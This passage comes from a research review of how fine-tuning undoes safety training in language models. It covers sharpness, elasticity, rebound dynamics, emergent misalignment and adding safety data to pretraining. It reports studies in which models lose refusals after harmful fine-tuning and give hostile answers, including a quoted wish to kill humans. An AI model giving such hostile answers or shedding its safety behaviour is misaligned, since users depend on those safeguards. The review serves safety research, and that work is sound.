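Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that the main cause of a model's sharpness is the learning rate, which developers usually lower towards the end of pretraining. Longer pretraining may not itself make a model sharp.

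The valley with one weight shows why this could matter. A gradient step with learning rate *η* multiplies the weight's distance from the bottom by 1 − *ηκ*. If the curvature *κ* is greater than 2/*η*, each step overshoots the bottom and leaves the weight further from it, so training can't settle there. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 raises this limit from a curvature of 20 to 200, which lets training settle in much sharper valleys. Language models are trained with more complicated optimisers, so the exact limit may not apply.

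Rofin and colleagues tested the idea on SmolLM3-3B, an open model whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and then lowered it. The model's sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and jumped when the rate began to fall. The amount of skill it lost in a fixed fine-tuning run jumped at the same point. The timing suggests a link, but this is only one pretraining run, and they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

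The small models that Springer and colleagues pretrained complicate this account. Every run ended at a learning rate of zero, and the longer runs still produced more sensitive models. But a longer run on the same kind of schedule also includes more steps at low learning rates, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of training length from that of low learning rates.

In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, lowering the learning rate in some runs and holding it constant after a short warm-up in others. They then fine-tuned each model on the same instruction data, trying a wide range of learning rates and using the best one for each model. The table shows how many points the constant-rate models' average test scores were above or below that of the best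 model with a falling rate.

| Model pretrained at a constant rate | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |

The order reversed in all three comparisons. It also reversed when Yano and colleagues added a midtraining stage and kept the learning rate constant through that too, with gains after fine-tuning of 0.8 points for the smaller model and 1.1 for the larger. The differences are small, and the scores after fine-tuning combine new skills with old ones, so they don't measure forgetting alone. The models with a falling rate were two to three times as sharp. Among the 1-billion-parameter models, sharper models tended to score lower after fine-tuning (correlation −0.709), though there were only a few models to compare.

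### Training for flatness

If sharpness causes the damage, pretraining that keeps a model flat should reduce it. Watts and colleagues tested three ways of doing this in models with 20 to 150 million parameters: sharpness-aware minimisation, a higher peak learning rate, and a shorter annealing period (the final phase, when the learning rate falls).

Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, looks for weights whose surroundings also have low loss. Each training step has four parts:

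1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current weights, using a batch of examples.
2. Move the weights a short fixed distance uphill, in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. Compute the gradient again at this worse point.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with the second gradient.

Two valleys can have equally low floors but different curvatures, say 2 and 8. Moving uphill from the floor by 0.05, the distance Watts and colleagues used, raises the loss by 0.0025 in the first valley and 0.01 in the second. SAM's objective therefore favours the flatter valley, while the ordinary training loss is the same at both floors. SAM computes a second gradient at every step, which roughly doubles the compute needed for training.

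The researchers ran more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning experiments on five datasets of code, mathematics, instructions and music. They compared models at the same loss on the new task, so a model could not appear robust just because it had learned less. The largest reported gain was in a 60-million-parameter model pretrained on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned on code. Its pretraining loss rose by 0.5 with AdamW, the standard optimiser, but by only 0.1 with SAM, or 80% less. The gain was smallest for general instructions, probably because they were closest to the pretraining text.

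Watts and colleagues found that SAM models forgot less than other models with equal pretraining loss. This suggests that SAM does more than slow pretraining down, which would have the same effect as stopping early. The SAM models also had lower curvature in the direction each fine-tuning run had taken, and they attribute the reduced forgetting to this rather than to smaller weight changes. These measurements are better evidence than a test with random noise alone.

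Adjusting the learning rate also reduced forgetting, without a change of optimiser. Higher peak rates consistently reduced it, even when they made the base model worse. Annealing over the last 5% of training gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting, whereas annealing over the last 20% gave the best base model. A developer who picks the schedule with the lowest base-model loss may therefore get a more fragile model.

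In the most practical experiment, Watts and colleagues changed only midtraining. They took OLMo-2-1B, already pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, and midtrained one copy with AdamW and another with SAM on 50 billion tokens. The AdamW copy averaged 43.2 on a set of standard tests and the SAM copy 42.9. After fine-tuning on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems, the SAM copy lost 31% less of its general ability than the AdamW copy. It lost 35% less after fine-tuning on general instructions and 22% less after fine-tuning on another mathematics set. For fine-tuning on music data, the paper's results section reports an improvement with SAM, but its conclusion reports none.

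The SAM copy's average score also fell less under quantization, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. With 4 bits per weight, the average fell to 40.6 for the SAM copy and 38.9 for the AdamW copy, and the SAM copy's drop was 40% smaller. Most of the difference comes from one of the ten tests, a set of school mathematics problems, on which the SAM copy scored 35.2 and the AdamW copy 21.6. Without that test, the SAM copy's drop would be about 17% smaller.

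Changing how fine-tuning is done can also reduce the damage. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the overtraining setting that Springer and colleagues studied, but shifts training gradually from the pretraining text to the new instructions. Overtraining did less damage with this gradual shift than with an abrupt switch, and mixing in some pretraining text throughout had a similar benefit. The harm from longer pretraining therefore depends partly on how fine-tuning begins.

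### Whether values behave the same way

None of these experiments used harmful data, and none measured refusals or emergent misalignment. Most of the models were tiny, and the largest had 8 billion parameters. We can't assume the results apply to a model's values, because they concern the curvature of the pretraining loss, and that loss can stay low while refusals disappear.

Another reason for caution is that, in Chen and colleagues' measurements, harmful fine-tuning moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights only about 1/44 as far as ordinary fine-tuning at a high learning rate. Damage to general ability grows with the square of that distance, so at equal curvature the harmful run should do about 1/2,000 as much. Sharp pretraining could therefore matter a great deal for ordinary fine-tuning and very little for the capabilities that survive a short harmful run. It would explain lost refusals only if it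 also made refusals sensitive to weight changes in the direction of harmful fine-tuning, which none of these studies tested.

The effect could go either way. Rofin and colleagues describe sharper models as quicker to learn new features and to lose old ones, which suggests they might pick up harmful behaviour faster. But longer pretraining also exposes a model more to the values in its data, which might make those values harder to remove. The fine-tuning method could matter too, since most harmful runs use LoRA, which Watts and colleagues did not test.

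The two midtrained copies of OLMo-2-1B would allow a direct test. An experimenter could give both the same safety training, fine-tune each on matched harmful and harmless answers, and compare how many refusals they lose and how often they give hostile answers to ordinary questions.

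## The view that later training pulls a model back towards its pretrained behaviour

Sharpness may help predict how easily later training damages a model, but not how the damaged model will behave. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that it will behave like the model that came out of pretraining. They argue that post-training moves a model away from its pretrained behaviour, and that even a little further training lets it return. They call this elasticity. If they are right, a short harmful run can undo a much longer course of safety training because the model learned the harmful behaviour in pretraining and never lost it, so the run has little to teach.

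The account predicts that pretrained models will show resistance: it should be harder to train them away from their original behaviour than back towards it. It also predicts that aligned models will show rebound: training in the opposite direction should quickly reverse their alignment, and do so faster the more alignment training they have had. Rebound matters more for vulnerability, because it implies that extra safety training could make a model's safety fall faster during later harmful fine-tuning.

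### The compression argument

The theory behind elasticity treats a language model as a file compressor. A compressor can use the model's predictions to give each token a code of −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to that token. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/16 takes four. The total code length is the training loss in different units, so a model that predicts a dataset well also compresses it well.

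Ji and colleagues imagine a model of limited size that has to compress three datasets together: a huge one for pretraining, a small one for alignment and an even smaller one for later fine-tuning. Each dataset counts in proportion to its size. Let *k* be the size of the pretraining data divided by that of the alignment data. Their theorem states that as the fine-tuning data grow, the model's compression of the alignment data changes *k* times as fast as its compression of the pretraining data, up to a constant factor.

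They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both springs, so stiffness times stretch is equal for each. If one spring is 1,000 times as stiff as the other, a pull that stretches the soft spring by 10 centimetres stretches the stiff one by a tenth of a millimetre. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, and the change in KL divergence between the model's output and each dataset corresponds to stretch. Pretraining data can be thousands of times larger than alignment data, so nearly all the change should be in the model's divergence from the alignment data.

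The theorem is weaker support for this view than the analogy suggests. It does not account for the order of training, because it assumes a model that compresses all three datasets at once. In practice, developers train on the datasets in sequence, and the most recent data have an influence far out of proportion to their size. A few thousand alignment examples could hardly have changed the model if only dataset size mattered.

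The theorem also doesn't establish that the model moves towards its pretrained behaviour. Ji and colleagues interpret it to mean that the model gets worse at compressing both datasets, and much worse at compressing the alignment data. That is a reason to expect alignment to fade first, which is a weaker claim than that the model returns to its base behaviour. The direction of change is also unclear. The proof measures compression as a constant minus the compressed length, so a higher value should mean better compression, but Ji and colleagues treat it as worse. They name a different weakness, their assumption that the probabilities in every dataset follow the same heavy-tailed distribution.

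### Experiments on resistance and rebound

The experiments are better evidence. To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned a base model and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They then trained each checkpoint on the other checkpoints' answers to new prompts. Training the first checkpoint on the second one's answers moves it further from the base model, while training the second on the first one's answers moves it back towards the base model.

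They did this with Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B, on datasets of general instructions, truthful answers and safe answers. The training loss was lower going backwards in all 27 comparisons. The gap was largest at 0.227 against 0.323 and smallest at 0.1719 against 0.1721. But the loss also depends on how predictable the target answers are. If a model's answers became more varied as fine-tuning went on, the loss would be higher in the forward direction even without any pull towards the base model.

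The rebound experiment comes closer to harmful fine-tuning. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 "positive" examples, and then on between 100 and 2,000 "negative" ones. In one version, the positive examples were favourable film reviews and the negative ones were unfavourable reviews, and a classifier measured how often the model continued a review favourably. In the other, the examples were safe and unsafe answers to questions about harmful subjects, taken from the BeaverTails dataset, and a second model scored the safety of the trained model's answers.

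Models with more positive training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster. The decline then slowed and levelled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the fast phase to rebound, while the model is still far from its pretrained behaviour, and the slow phase to resistance, once it has come close. The steeper early drop isn't surprising by itself, because a model that starts higher has further to fall. But they also report that the models with more positive training ended with worse scores than the others, which a higher starting point can't explain.

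This is a controlled experiment on training history, but it covers a narrow range of conditions. Ji and colleagues also found rebound when they used DPO for the reversal, trained on negative examples before positive ones, or used a model with 72 billion parameters. All three checks used film reviews, so they don't show that safety behaves the same way.

Ji and colleagues also compared base models by size and length of pretraining. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, larger ones declined faster at first and more slowly later. TinyLlama, a small open model, showed the same pattern with longer pretraining across checkpoints at 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens. An additional test on film reviews also found it at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion tokens.

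Both trends fit the theory, since more pretraining data should strengthen the pull back towards pretrained behaviour. The TinyLlama result also fits the sharpness explanation, because Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining made small models more sensitive to any change in their weights. The checkpoints may also differ in learning rate, as the OLMo-1B ones did. Sharpness doesn't obviously explain why the later decline was slower, which gives elasticity some advantage. A stricter test would check the theorem's prediction that going from 2 to 3 trillion tokens should raise the ratio between the two rates of change by half. Ji and colleagues checked only the order of the curves and left quantitative analysis to future work.

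### A rebound force and a driving force

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derived rebound differently, by working out how one gradient step changes a model's alignment. Their derivation doesn't assume that the model compresses all its training data at once. Their alignment score, *S*, is the probability that the model gives an aligned answer to a random prompt. "Aligned" can mean safe, favourable or any other property that a judge can check.

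The full result covers answers of any length, but the simplest case has answers one token long. Each possible token then counts as either an aligned or a non-aligned answer. The simplest case also assumes an identity kernel. The kernel is a table recording how much a training step on one answer changes the model's score for another, and with an identity kernel each answer affects only itself. The change in *S* after one step is then approximately

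Δ*S* ≈ *η* · *π*⁺*π*⁻ · [ Σ(*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)*p*ᵢ − *π*⁺Σ*a*ᵢ² + *π*⁻Σ*b*ᵢ² ]

where the sums run over all possible answers *i*, and

- *η* is the learning rate;
- *π*⁺ is the model's current probability of giving an aligned answer, which equals *S* in this case, and *π*⁻ is 1 − *π*⁺;
- *a*ᵢ is the probability of answer *i* given that the model's answer is aligned;
- *b*ᵢ is the probability of answer *i* given that the model's answer is not aligned;
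- *p*ᵢ is the share of answer *i* in the fine-tuning data.

The first sum in the brackets is the driving force. It is positive when the new data resemble the model's aligned answers and negative when they resemble its non-aligned ones. The other two terms make up the rebound force. The sum of squares measures how concentrated the probability is. It is 1 when a single answer has all the probability and 0.25 when four answers share it equally.

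Suppose a model gives aligned answers 90% of the time, and these consist of two distinct answers in the proportions 0.8 and 0.2. The sum of the squared proportions is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If the non-aligned answers are spread evenly over four, their sum of squares is 0.25. The rebound force is then −0.9 × 0.68 + 0.1 × 0.25, or about −0.59. If the aligned answers are also spread evenly over four, the force is −0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.25 = −0.20. Two models with the same alignment score can therefore have rebound forces that differ by a factor of about three.

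Harmful fine-tuning data, spread evenly over the same four non-aligned answers, add a driving force of −0.25 to each model, bringing the totals to about −0.84 and −0.45. The model with concentrated answers loses alignment nearly twice as fast, even though the harmful data are identical.

### Why deeper alignment doesn't always reverse faster

The factor *π*⁺*π*⁻ multiplies both forces. At 90% alignment it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and it shrinks towards zero as the model approaches certainty. The table repeats the concentrated example at four levels of alignment with the same harmful data. The last column gives the change in *S* per unit of learning rate.

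| Aligned probability | Rebound force | Driving force | Multiplier | Change in *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.22 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.116 |
| 70% | −0.40 | −0.25 | 0.21 | −0.137 |
| 90% | −0.59 | −0.25 | 0.09 | −0.075 |
| 99% | −0.67 | −0.25 | 0.0099 | −0.009 |

The rebound force grows throughout the table, but the speed of reversal peaks near the middle. A model at 99% initially loses its alignment about fifteen times more slowly than one at 70%. The rule that deeper alignment reverses faster therefore holds only in some cases. In this example, it holds from 50% to 70% but not above that.

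The near-certain model isn't permanently safe. As its alignment declines, the multiplier grows and the decline speeds up. This pattern resembles the delayed, steep rise in Schreiber and Goldstein's DeepSeek-V3.1 run, although nobody has fitted the formula to that run.

The arithmetic is more complicated for longer answers, because the full formula applies the multiplier at every token, given the text so far, and weights each position by how likely the model is to reach it. A model that averages 90% might be close to 100% on most prompts and near 50% on a few, and those few would then account for most of the early loss.

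### A rebound with no memory of pretraining

The rebound force comes from an ordinary property of gradient steps, and the formula contains no term for the pretrained model. A step raises each answer's score in proportion to its share of the new data and lowers it in proportion to the probability the model currently gives it. The model's most likely answers therefore lose the most, unless the new data contain them too. If the new data match the model's current output exactly, the increases and decreases cancel and the scores stay the same.

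"Rebound" in Huang and colleagues' sense therefore needn't end at the base model. In the example, the rebound force reaches zero when *S* has fallen to about 27% if the aligned answers are concentrated, or to 50% if they are evenly spread. These levels don't depend on the base model's score. Pretraining can still matter indirectly, by shaping the kernel and how probability is spread within each group of answers. But the formula gives a reason for fast reversal that doesn't depend on a large dataset pulling the model back.

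It also predicts that misaligned models should rebound, since the same terms push *S* upwards when most of a model's answers are non-aligned. Huang and colleagues tested both directions on open base models with only light instruction training, using 8,192 examples per stage. When they trained models on safe answers and then on unsafe ones, the safety rate quickly fell back to its starting level, however long the first stage had lasted. When they trained models on harmful advice and then on correct advice, a few steps removed most of the misalignment. The second result rests on only 44 test prompts, but it agrees with Ji and colleagues' film-review experiment, where the effect also appeared whether positive or negative training came first.

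### Whether varied refusals last longer

On this view, a model that has learned one stock refusal should lose its safety faster than a model that has learned many different safe replies. This is the view's most useful prediction, because a developer can change how concentrated a model's aligned answers are.

Huang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with three random seeds. They took the harmful requests in a benchmark called HEx-PHI and paired them with four sets of safe answers:

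1. one fixed refusal, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that";
2. a random choice from 10 stock refusals;
3. safe answers written by another model, Qwen3-8B;
4. the same answers rewritten in 10 styles, such as witty, poetic and technical.

After this safety training, they fine-tuned each model either on harmful answers to the requests or on Alpaca, the set of general instructions. Alpaca has little to do with safety, so its driving force should be small and most of the change should come from rebound.

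Models trained on the more varied sets reached higher safety rates. During the second stage, models trained on narrower sets lost safety faster than the others when compared at the same safety rate, with both the harmful data and Alpaca. Comparing models at the same rate removes most of the effect of the multiplier and of the different starting points.

If each stock refusal were a single token, the formula would predict a very large gap. The squared probabilities sum to 1 for one refusal and to 0.1 for ten equally likely refusals. At 90% alignment, with the same non-aligned answers as before, the rebound forces would be about −0.88 and −0.07. Real refusals share much of their wording (three of the ten begin with "I'm sorry, but"), so the true difference should be far smaller. Huang and colleagues report the order of the four sets but don't estimate the size of the effect.

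The four sets also differ in content as well as variety. Answers written by Qwen3-8B can engage with the request, whereas a stock refusal is one short sentence that fits any request. Training on Qwen3-8B's answers may therefore teach the model something different about harmful requests, apart from any effect of concentration. The cleanest comparison is between one stock refusal and ten. The safety test also used the same HEx-PHI requests as the training, so it shows how well the models kept a learned response but not whether varied training protects them on new requests.

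Even so, this is a controlled result about values, and the research on sharpness has no such result. The base models and the second training stage were the same, and only the earlier safety data changed.

The theory rests on two main assumptions. First, each step is small enough for a first-order approximation, which ignores effects that grow with the square of the learning rate. Second, the kernel stays relatively stable, so the pattern of which answers affect which others hardly changes during fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues chose conditions that suit both assumptions, using full fine-tuning at learning rates of 10⁻⁶ or less. They say it is unclear whether the kernel is stable at industrial scale. The derivation of the two forces covers only supervised fine-tuning, and the experiments did not include LoRA.

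### Whether the damaged model resembles the base model

Elasticity implies that a damaged model should resemble its base model. Giordani (2025) argues in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that it does, and that emergent misalignment is the erosion of earlier alignment. The study compares three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruct model, and the instruct model after fine-tuning on insecure code.

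Giordani gave all three versions a question about wishes and a harmful answer in which the assistant wishes it could kill dangerous humans. The base and insecure-code models assigned the answer similarly high probabilities, while the instruct model's probabilities dropped as the answer became more unethical. After the words "I wish I could", the instruct model strongly favoured continuations such as "help". The other two spread their probability more widely, across words including "control" and "erase".

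Giordani reports that the pattern holds across datasets, but the main evidence is this one example. The example also shows only that two models lack a restraint that the third has. The base model could lack it because it has never learned to answer as a helpful assistant, and the insecure-code model could lack it because it has learned to answer as a harmful one. Giordani doesn't present the wider analysis as definitive causal proof.

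Harmless fine-tuning provides some evidence that later training pulls a model back towards its pretrained behaviour. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two instruct models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. They chose the examples by the size of the gradient each one produced, which measures how strongly it pushes the weights. They then measured the KL divergence from each fine-tuned model to the pretrained model and to the original aligned one.

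| Model and examples chosen | KL to pretrained | KL to aligned | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, moderate gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, large gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, moderate gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

In both families, the less safe model was closer to the pretrained one. The return was only partial, since the Llama model stayed much closer to its aligned version than to its base. Answer length may also explain the shift. Bach and colleagues found that the examples with large gradients tended to be tasks with very short answers, which clash with an instruct model's wordy style. Learning to answer briefly may bring a model's output closer to a base model's without restoring any pretrained values.

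They also looked for a return in the weights by comparing the gradients with the direction from the aligned weights to the pretrained ones, using only the 1,000 weights in each group that alignment had changed most. In the final layer, examples with large gradients matched this direction slightly better than those with moderate ones, for instance 0.119 against 0.104 in one part of the Qwen model, where 1 would be a perfect match. There was no difference in the middle layers.

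### Comparing misaligned models with their pretrained originals

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, made the most direct comparison for harmful fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen instruct models on several narrow datasets, including insecure code, risky financial advice and bad medical advice. They asked the fine-tuned models and the pretrained originals the same questions, sampled 50 or 100 answers to each, and had a judge model rate how harmless each answer was from 0 to 100.

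If harmful fine-tuning returns a model to its base, the fine-tuned and base models should have similar scores overall and do badly on the same questions. Zhang and colleagues tested the first prediction with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired scores differ systematically. They tested the second with the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. The table shows how many fine-tuned models had a significant result at the 0.01 level.

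| Questions | Overall scores differed | Scores correlated | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 from the original misalignment experiment | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0.28 |
| 320 about harmful subjects | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 0.30 |
| 1,414 ordinary user questions | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.30 |

With only 24 questions, a correlation of 0.28 could easily arise by chance. On the two larger sets, overall scores differed in 10 of 12 cases, and the correlations were real but weak. A correlation of 0.30 means the pretrained model's scores account for about 9% of the variation in the misaligned model's scores. Zhang and colleagues also compared how much the answers to each question varied, and those correlations were weaker, averaging between 0.18 and 0.22.

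Even the weak correlation may have little to do with a return to pretrained behaviour. Almost any model gives harmful answers to some questions, so two unrelated models might show a similar correlation. A comparison with a pretrained model from another family would settle this, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked one. They also note that base models don't follow instructions well, which could make the pretrained scores a poor reference and hide some real similarity.

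Another of their results is evidence against a simple return to pretrained behaviour. They used each model's internal activity while reading a question, before any harmful fine-tuning, to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be. This explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions, whether the activity came from the pretrained model or the instruct model. So the model's representation of a question before harmful fine-tuning matters, but the base model's representation isn't special. The pattern of harm also depended on the fine-tuning dataset. If every dataset simply returned the model to the same base, the patterns should have been nearly identical.

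Huang and colleagues also found that a model can keep traces of safety training after its behaviour has apparently returned to normal. They trained Gemma-2-2B on safe answers, reversed the training until the model's safety rate matched its starting level, and measured how well it still predicted the safe answers. In one run, the average log-probability per token was −1.376 before any safety training and −1.041 after 1,024 steps of safety training and a full reversal. This corresponds to a rise in typical token probability from about 25% to 35%. The model also relearned safe behaviour faster.

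The base-model experiment by Betley and colleagues is the hardest result to reconcile with a strict version of elasticity. Base models have no alignment training to lose, yet with the "assistant" template they gave far more misaligned answers after fine-tuning on insecure code than after fine-tuning on secure code. A return to pretrained behaviour can explain why a model stops refusing dangerous requests, since base models don't reliably refuse them, but not why harmful data make a model give hostile answers much more often than the base model does. The result is still consistent with a looser version, in which pretraining supplies the harmful behaviour and narrow fine-tuning makes it much more common. On that version, a model's vulnerability should depend more on what its pretraining data taught it than on the quantity of those data.

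## The view that what is learned during pretraining is harder to train away

Two models can perform equally well on a skill after post-training but lose very different amounts of it in the next round of training, possibly because they learned the skill at different stages. On this view, material scattered among billions of tokens of other text during pretraining survives later training better than the same material taught in a short burst at the end.

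Elasticity also implies that pretraining has a lasting effect, but this view gives developers more options. If later training pulls a model back towards its pretrained behaviour, a developer can try teaching the desired behaviour during pretraining. This early exposure should protect only the material that the developer moves into pretraining, whereas flatter pretraining should help a model keep whatever it has learned.

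### Mixing post-training data into pretraining

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, tested this idea by training models in three stages. They pretrained the models on C4, a large collection of web text, then post-trained them on a much smaller dataset, either music texts or FLAN, a set of instructions and answers. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on something else, such as chemistry texts, and measured how much the models retained from the second stage. Most models had 135 million parameters and were pretrained on about 10 billion tokens, while others had 1 billion parameters and were pretrained on about 20 billion.

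The main variable was the mixing fraction, *λ*, which is the share of the post-training dataset that a model also saw during pretraining. At *λ* = 1, the model saw the whole dataset once during pretraining. In the music experiments, the researchers measured the loss on unseen music texts immediately after post-training (the immediate loss) and again after the final fine-tuning run (the retained loss).

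In one experiment, post-training on music continued until the loss stopped improving, so every model had learned about as much as it could. Loss on music was then nearly the same regardless of how much music had been mixed into pretraining. After fine-tuning on chemistry, however, models that had seen more music in pretraining had lower loss on music. This held for music datasets of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens. A developer who tested the models only right after post-training would have missed this difference.

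The mixed models had also been trained on more music in total, which might explain the result. A second design removed this confound by giving every model one pass through the music data. With 300 million tokens and *λ* = 0.25, for example, a model was trained on 75 million of them during pretraining and the other 225 million during post-training. Moving music into pretraining made the immediate loss worse, because less music was left for post-training. It still improved the retained loss, so timing matters independently of quantity.

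Feng and colleagues conclude that the best split for retention lies between the two extremes, but they also say that the retained loss fell consistently as *λ* rose, which would put the best split at or near the all-pretraining end. The safer conclusion is that moving some of the music data into pretraining worked better than saving it all for post-training.

Both designs used a single learning rate for the final run. A lower learning rate makes a model forget less but also learn less, so the researchers then tried many settings and compared models at the same loss on the new task. At 135 million parameters, early exposure improved retention in all four combinations of datasets. At 1 billion parameters, it still helped models retain the music data but made no noticeable difference for FLAN. The benefit returned when the researchers replaced FLAN with Tulu 3, a more modern instruction dataset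 that includes some safety data. The evidence is therefore less consistent for ways of behaving than for knowledge of a subject.

They also looked for the effect in OLMo-2-7B, a released model whose pretraining they couldn't change. They took a version that had already been instruction-trained, fine-tuned it on 52 million tokens of chemistry, and measured how much the loss rose on 50,000 of its earlier instruction examples. The loss rose least on examples that the base model had already predicted well. Among examples that the instruction-trained model had predicted equally well before the chemistry run, forgetting was about four times smaller for those the base model had also predicted well. This is only a correlation, since those examples may differ from the rest in other ways.

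Baek, Monti and colleagues (*The Finetuner's Fallacy*, 2026) found a related benefit when the same data appeared in both pretraining and fine-tuning. They mixed 300 million tokens of music, chemistry or mathematical proofs into the pretraining data of a 1-billion-parameter model, repeating them many times over 200 billion tokens. When they later fine-tuned the model on the same subject, it lost less general knowledge than a model that had not been trained on the subject before, because it started closer to the goal and needed to change less.

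Early exposure can backfire when the dataset is small. With only 30 million tokens of music, Baek and colleagues had to repeat the data so often that the model began to memorise it. Introducing the music in the last tenth of pretraining worked better. A small set of carefully written safety documents could cause the same problem.

### Why early exposure might protect a skill

Feng and colleagues explain their results with the kind of two-layer linear network that Springer and colleagues used to study overtraining, which learns its strongest features first. Some features are shared, meaning that all three stages use them, though at different strengths. Others are specialised, meaning that only the post-training data use them. The argument has three steps:

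1. Pretraining on web text alone never uses the specialised features, so they stay at zero. If a share *α* of the pretraining data comes from the post-training set, a specialised feature of strength *β* gets an effective strength of *αβ*. With *β* = 20 and *α* = 0.03, that is 0.6. A network trained long enough to learn every feature stronger than 0.5 would learn it.
2. A feature that is at zero when post-training begins stays there, because the gradient for each layer is multiplied by the weights of the other. The unmixed network can therefore fit the new data only by changing shared features. The mixed network can use its specialised ones.
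3. The final fine-tuning run resets the shared features to the strengths its own data require, which erases what the unmixed network learned. It never activates the specialised features, so they receive no gradient and keep their values.

Two assumptions in the formal proof contradict each other. The first is that a shared feature's strength must grow by more than some minimum between pretraining and post-training, and that a conflicting specialised feature has less than half that minimum strength. The second is that the specialised feature is stronger than the shared one in the mixed data. Suppose the minimum is 10. In the post-training data, the shared feature's strength is then above 10 and the specialised feature's is below 5. Mixing in a share *α* of those data adds more than 10*α* to the shared feature and less than 5*α* to the specialised one, so the second assumption fails. The mechanism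 may still be right, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

The mechanism also works only if later training leaves the specialised features mostly unchanged. Training on chemistry texts rarely activates the features a model has learned for music. But training on harmful answers to dangerous requests is likely to activate the features a model uses to refuse, and to weaken them directly. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect earlier lessons to survive unrelated fine-tuning, but little basis for predicting what happens when fine-tuning contradicts them. Fine-tuning on insecure code is probably an intermediate case, since the requests are ordinary and only the answers are bad.

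Retention also depends on how post-training is done. Feng and colleagues tried replay, which here means mixing a little C4 text into post-training, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network so that it can't rely too heavily on any of them. At 135 million parameters, both improved retention beyond what early exposure achieved alone. At 1 billion, dropout still helped. Replay added little to the retention of music but helped the model keep its general ability.

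### When safety data enters pretraining

For *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They used only safe text for the first 0%, 20% or 60% of training, then added safety data made from harmful web pages. They rewrote some pages to explain the dangers and turned the worst into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. In one set of models, they also marked harmful passages with a special tag. They trained another model only on safe text, which amounts to filtering out everything harmful.

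Every model then received the same post-training, including some safety examples, followed by one pass through GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The researchers measured how often the models complied with harmful requests under two decoding methods, which turn a model's probabilities into text. Standard top-*k* decoding, here with *k* = 10, picks each token at random from the most likely candidates. SafeBeam develops ten possible answers in parallel and discards the half most likely to produce the harmful-content tag next.

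| Model tested | Safest start with top-*k* | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |

SafeBeam depends on the tag, so it works best when the model has had longest to associate the tag with harmful text. A simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity also separated safe from harmful text most cleanly when the tags had been present from the start. Top-*k* decoding makes no special use of the tag. Sam and colleagues hypothesise that a model without this aid may benefit from learning general language and facts first, because safety training can then build on stable representations. Even with SafeBeam, the earliest start wasn't always best, as models better resisted jailbreak prompts optimised against them when safety data had started at 20% or 60%.

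The mathematics run supports the view in one respect. With top-*k* decoding, a 60% start was among the safest choices before that run but not after it, so the effect of safety data introduced late seems to have been easier to train away. But the models also differ in how much safety data they were trained on, because a 0% start spreads it over all 600 billion tokens and a 60% start over only the last 240 billion. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety data didn't consistently make models safer. Quantity therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the best start could still reflect a trade-off between quantity and timing.

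Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) made a more closely matched comparison in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They wrote short first-person comments about values and inserted them into about 10% of the pretraining documents. One model with 3 billion parameters was trained on the comments throughout 500 billion tokens of pretraining, and another only in the final phase. Both models were trained on the same tokens overall and had identical post-training.

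The model with early exposure followed the written principles more closely and chose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas that its training had not covered. Its advantage on the dilemmas was about 19 percentage points, compared with about 4 in a pair of smaller models with less pretraining. Late exposure was at least as good for resisting jailbreaks. These tests came right after post-training, so they don't show how well either model's values would survive further training.

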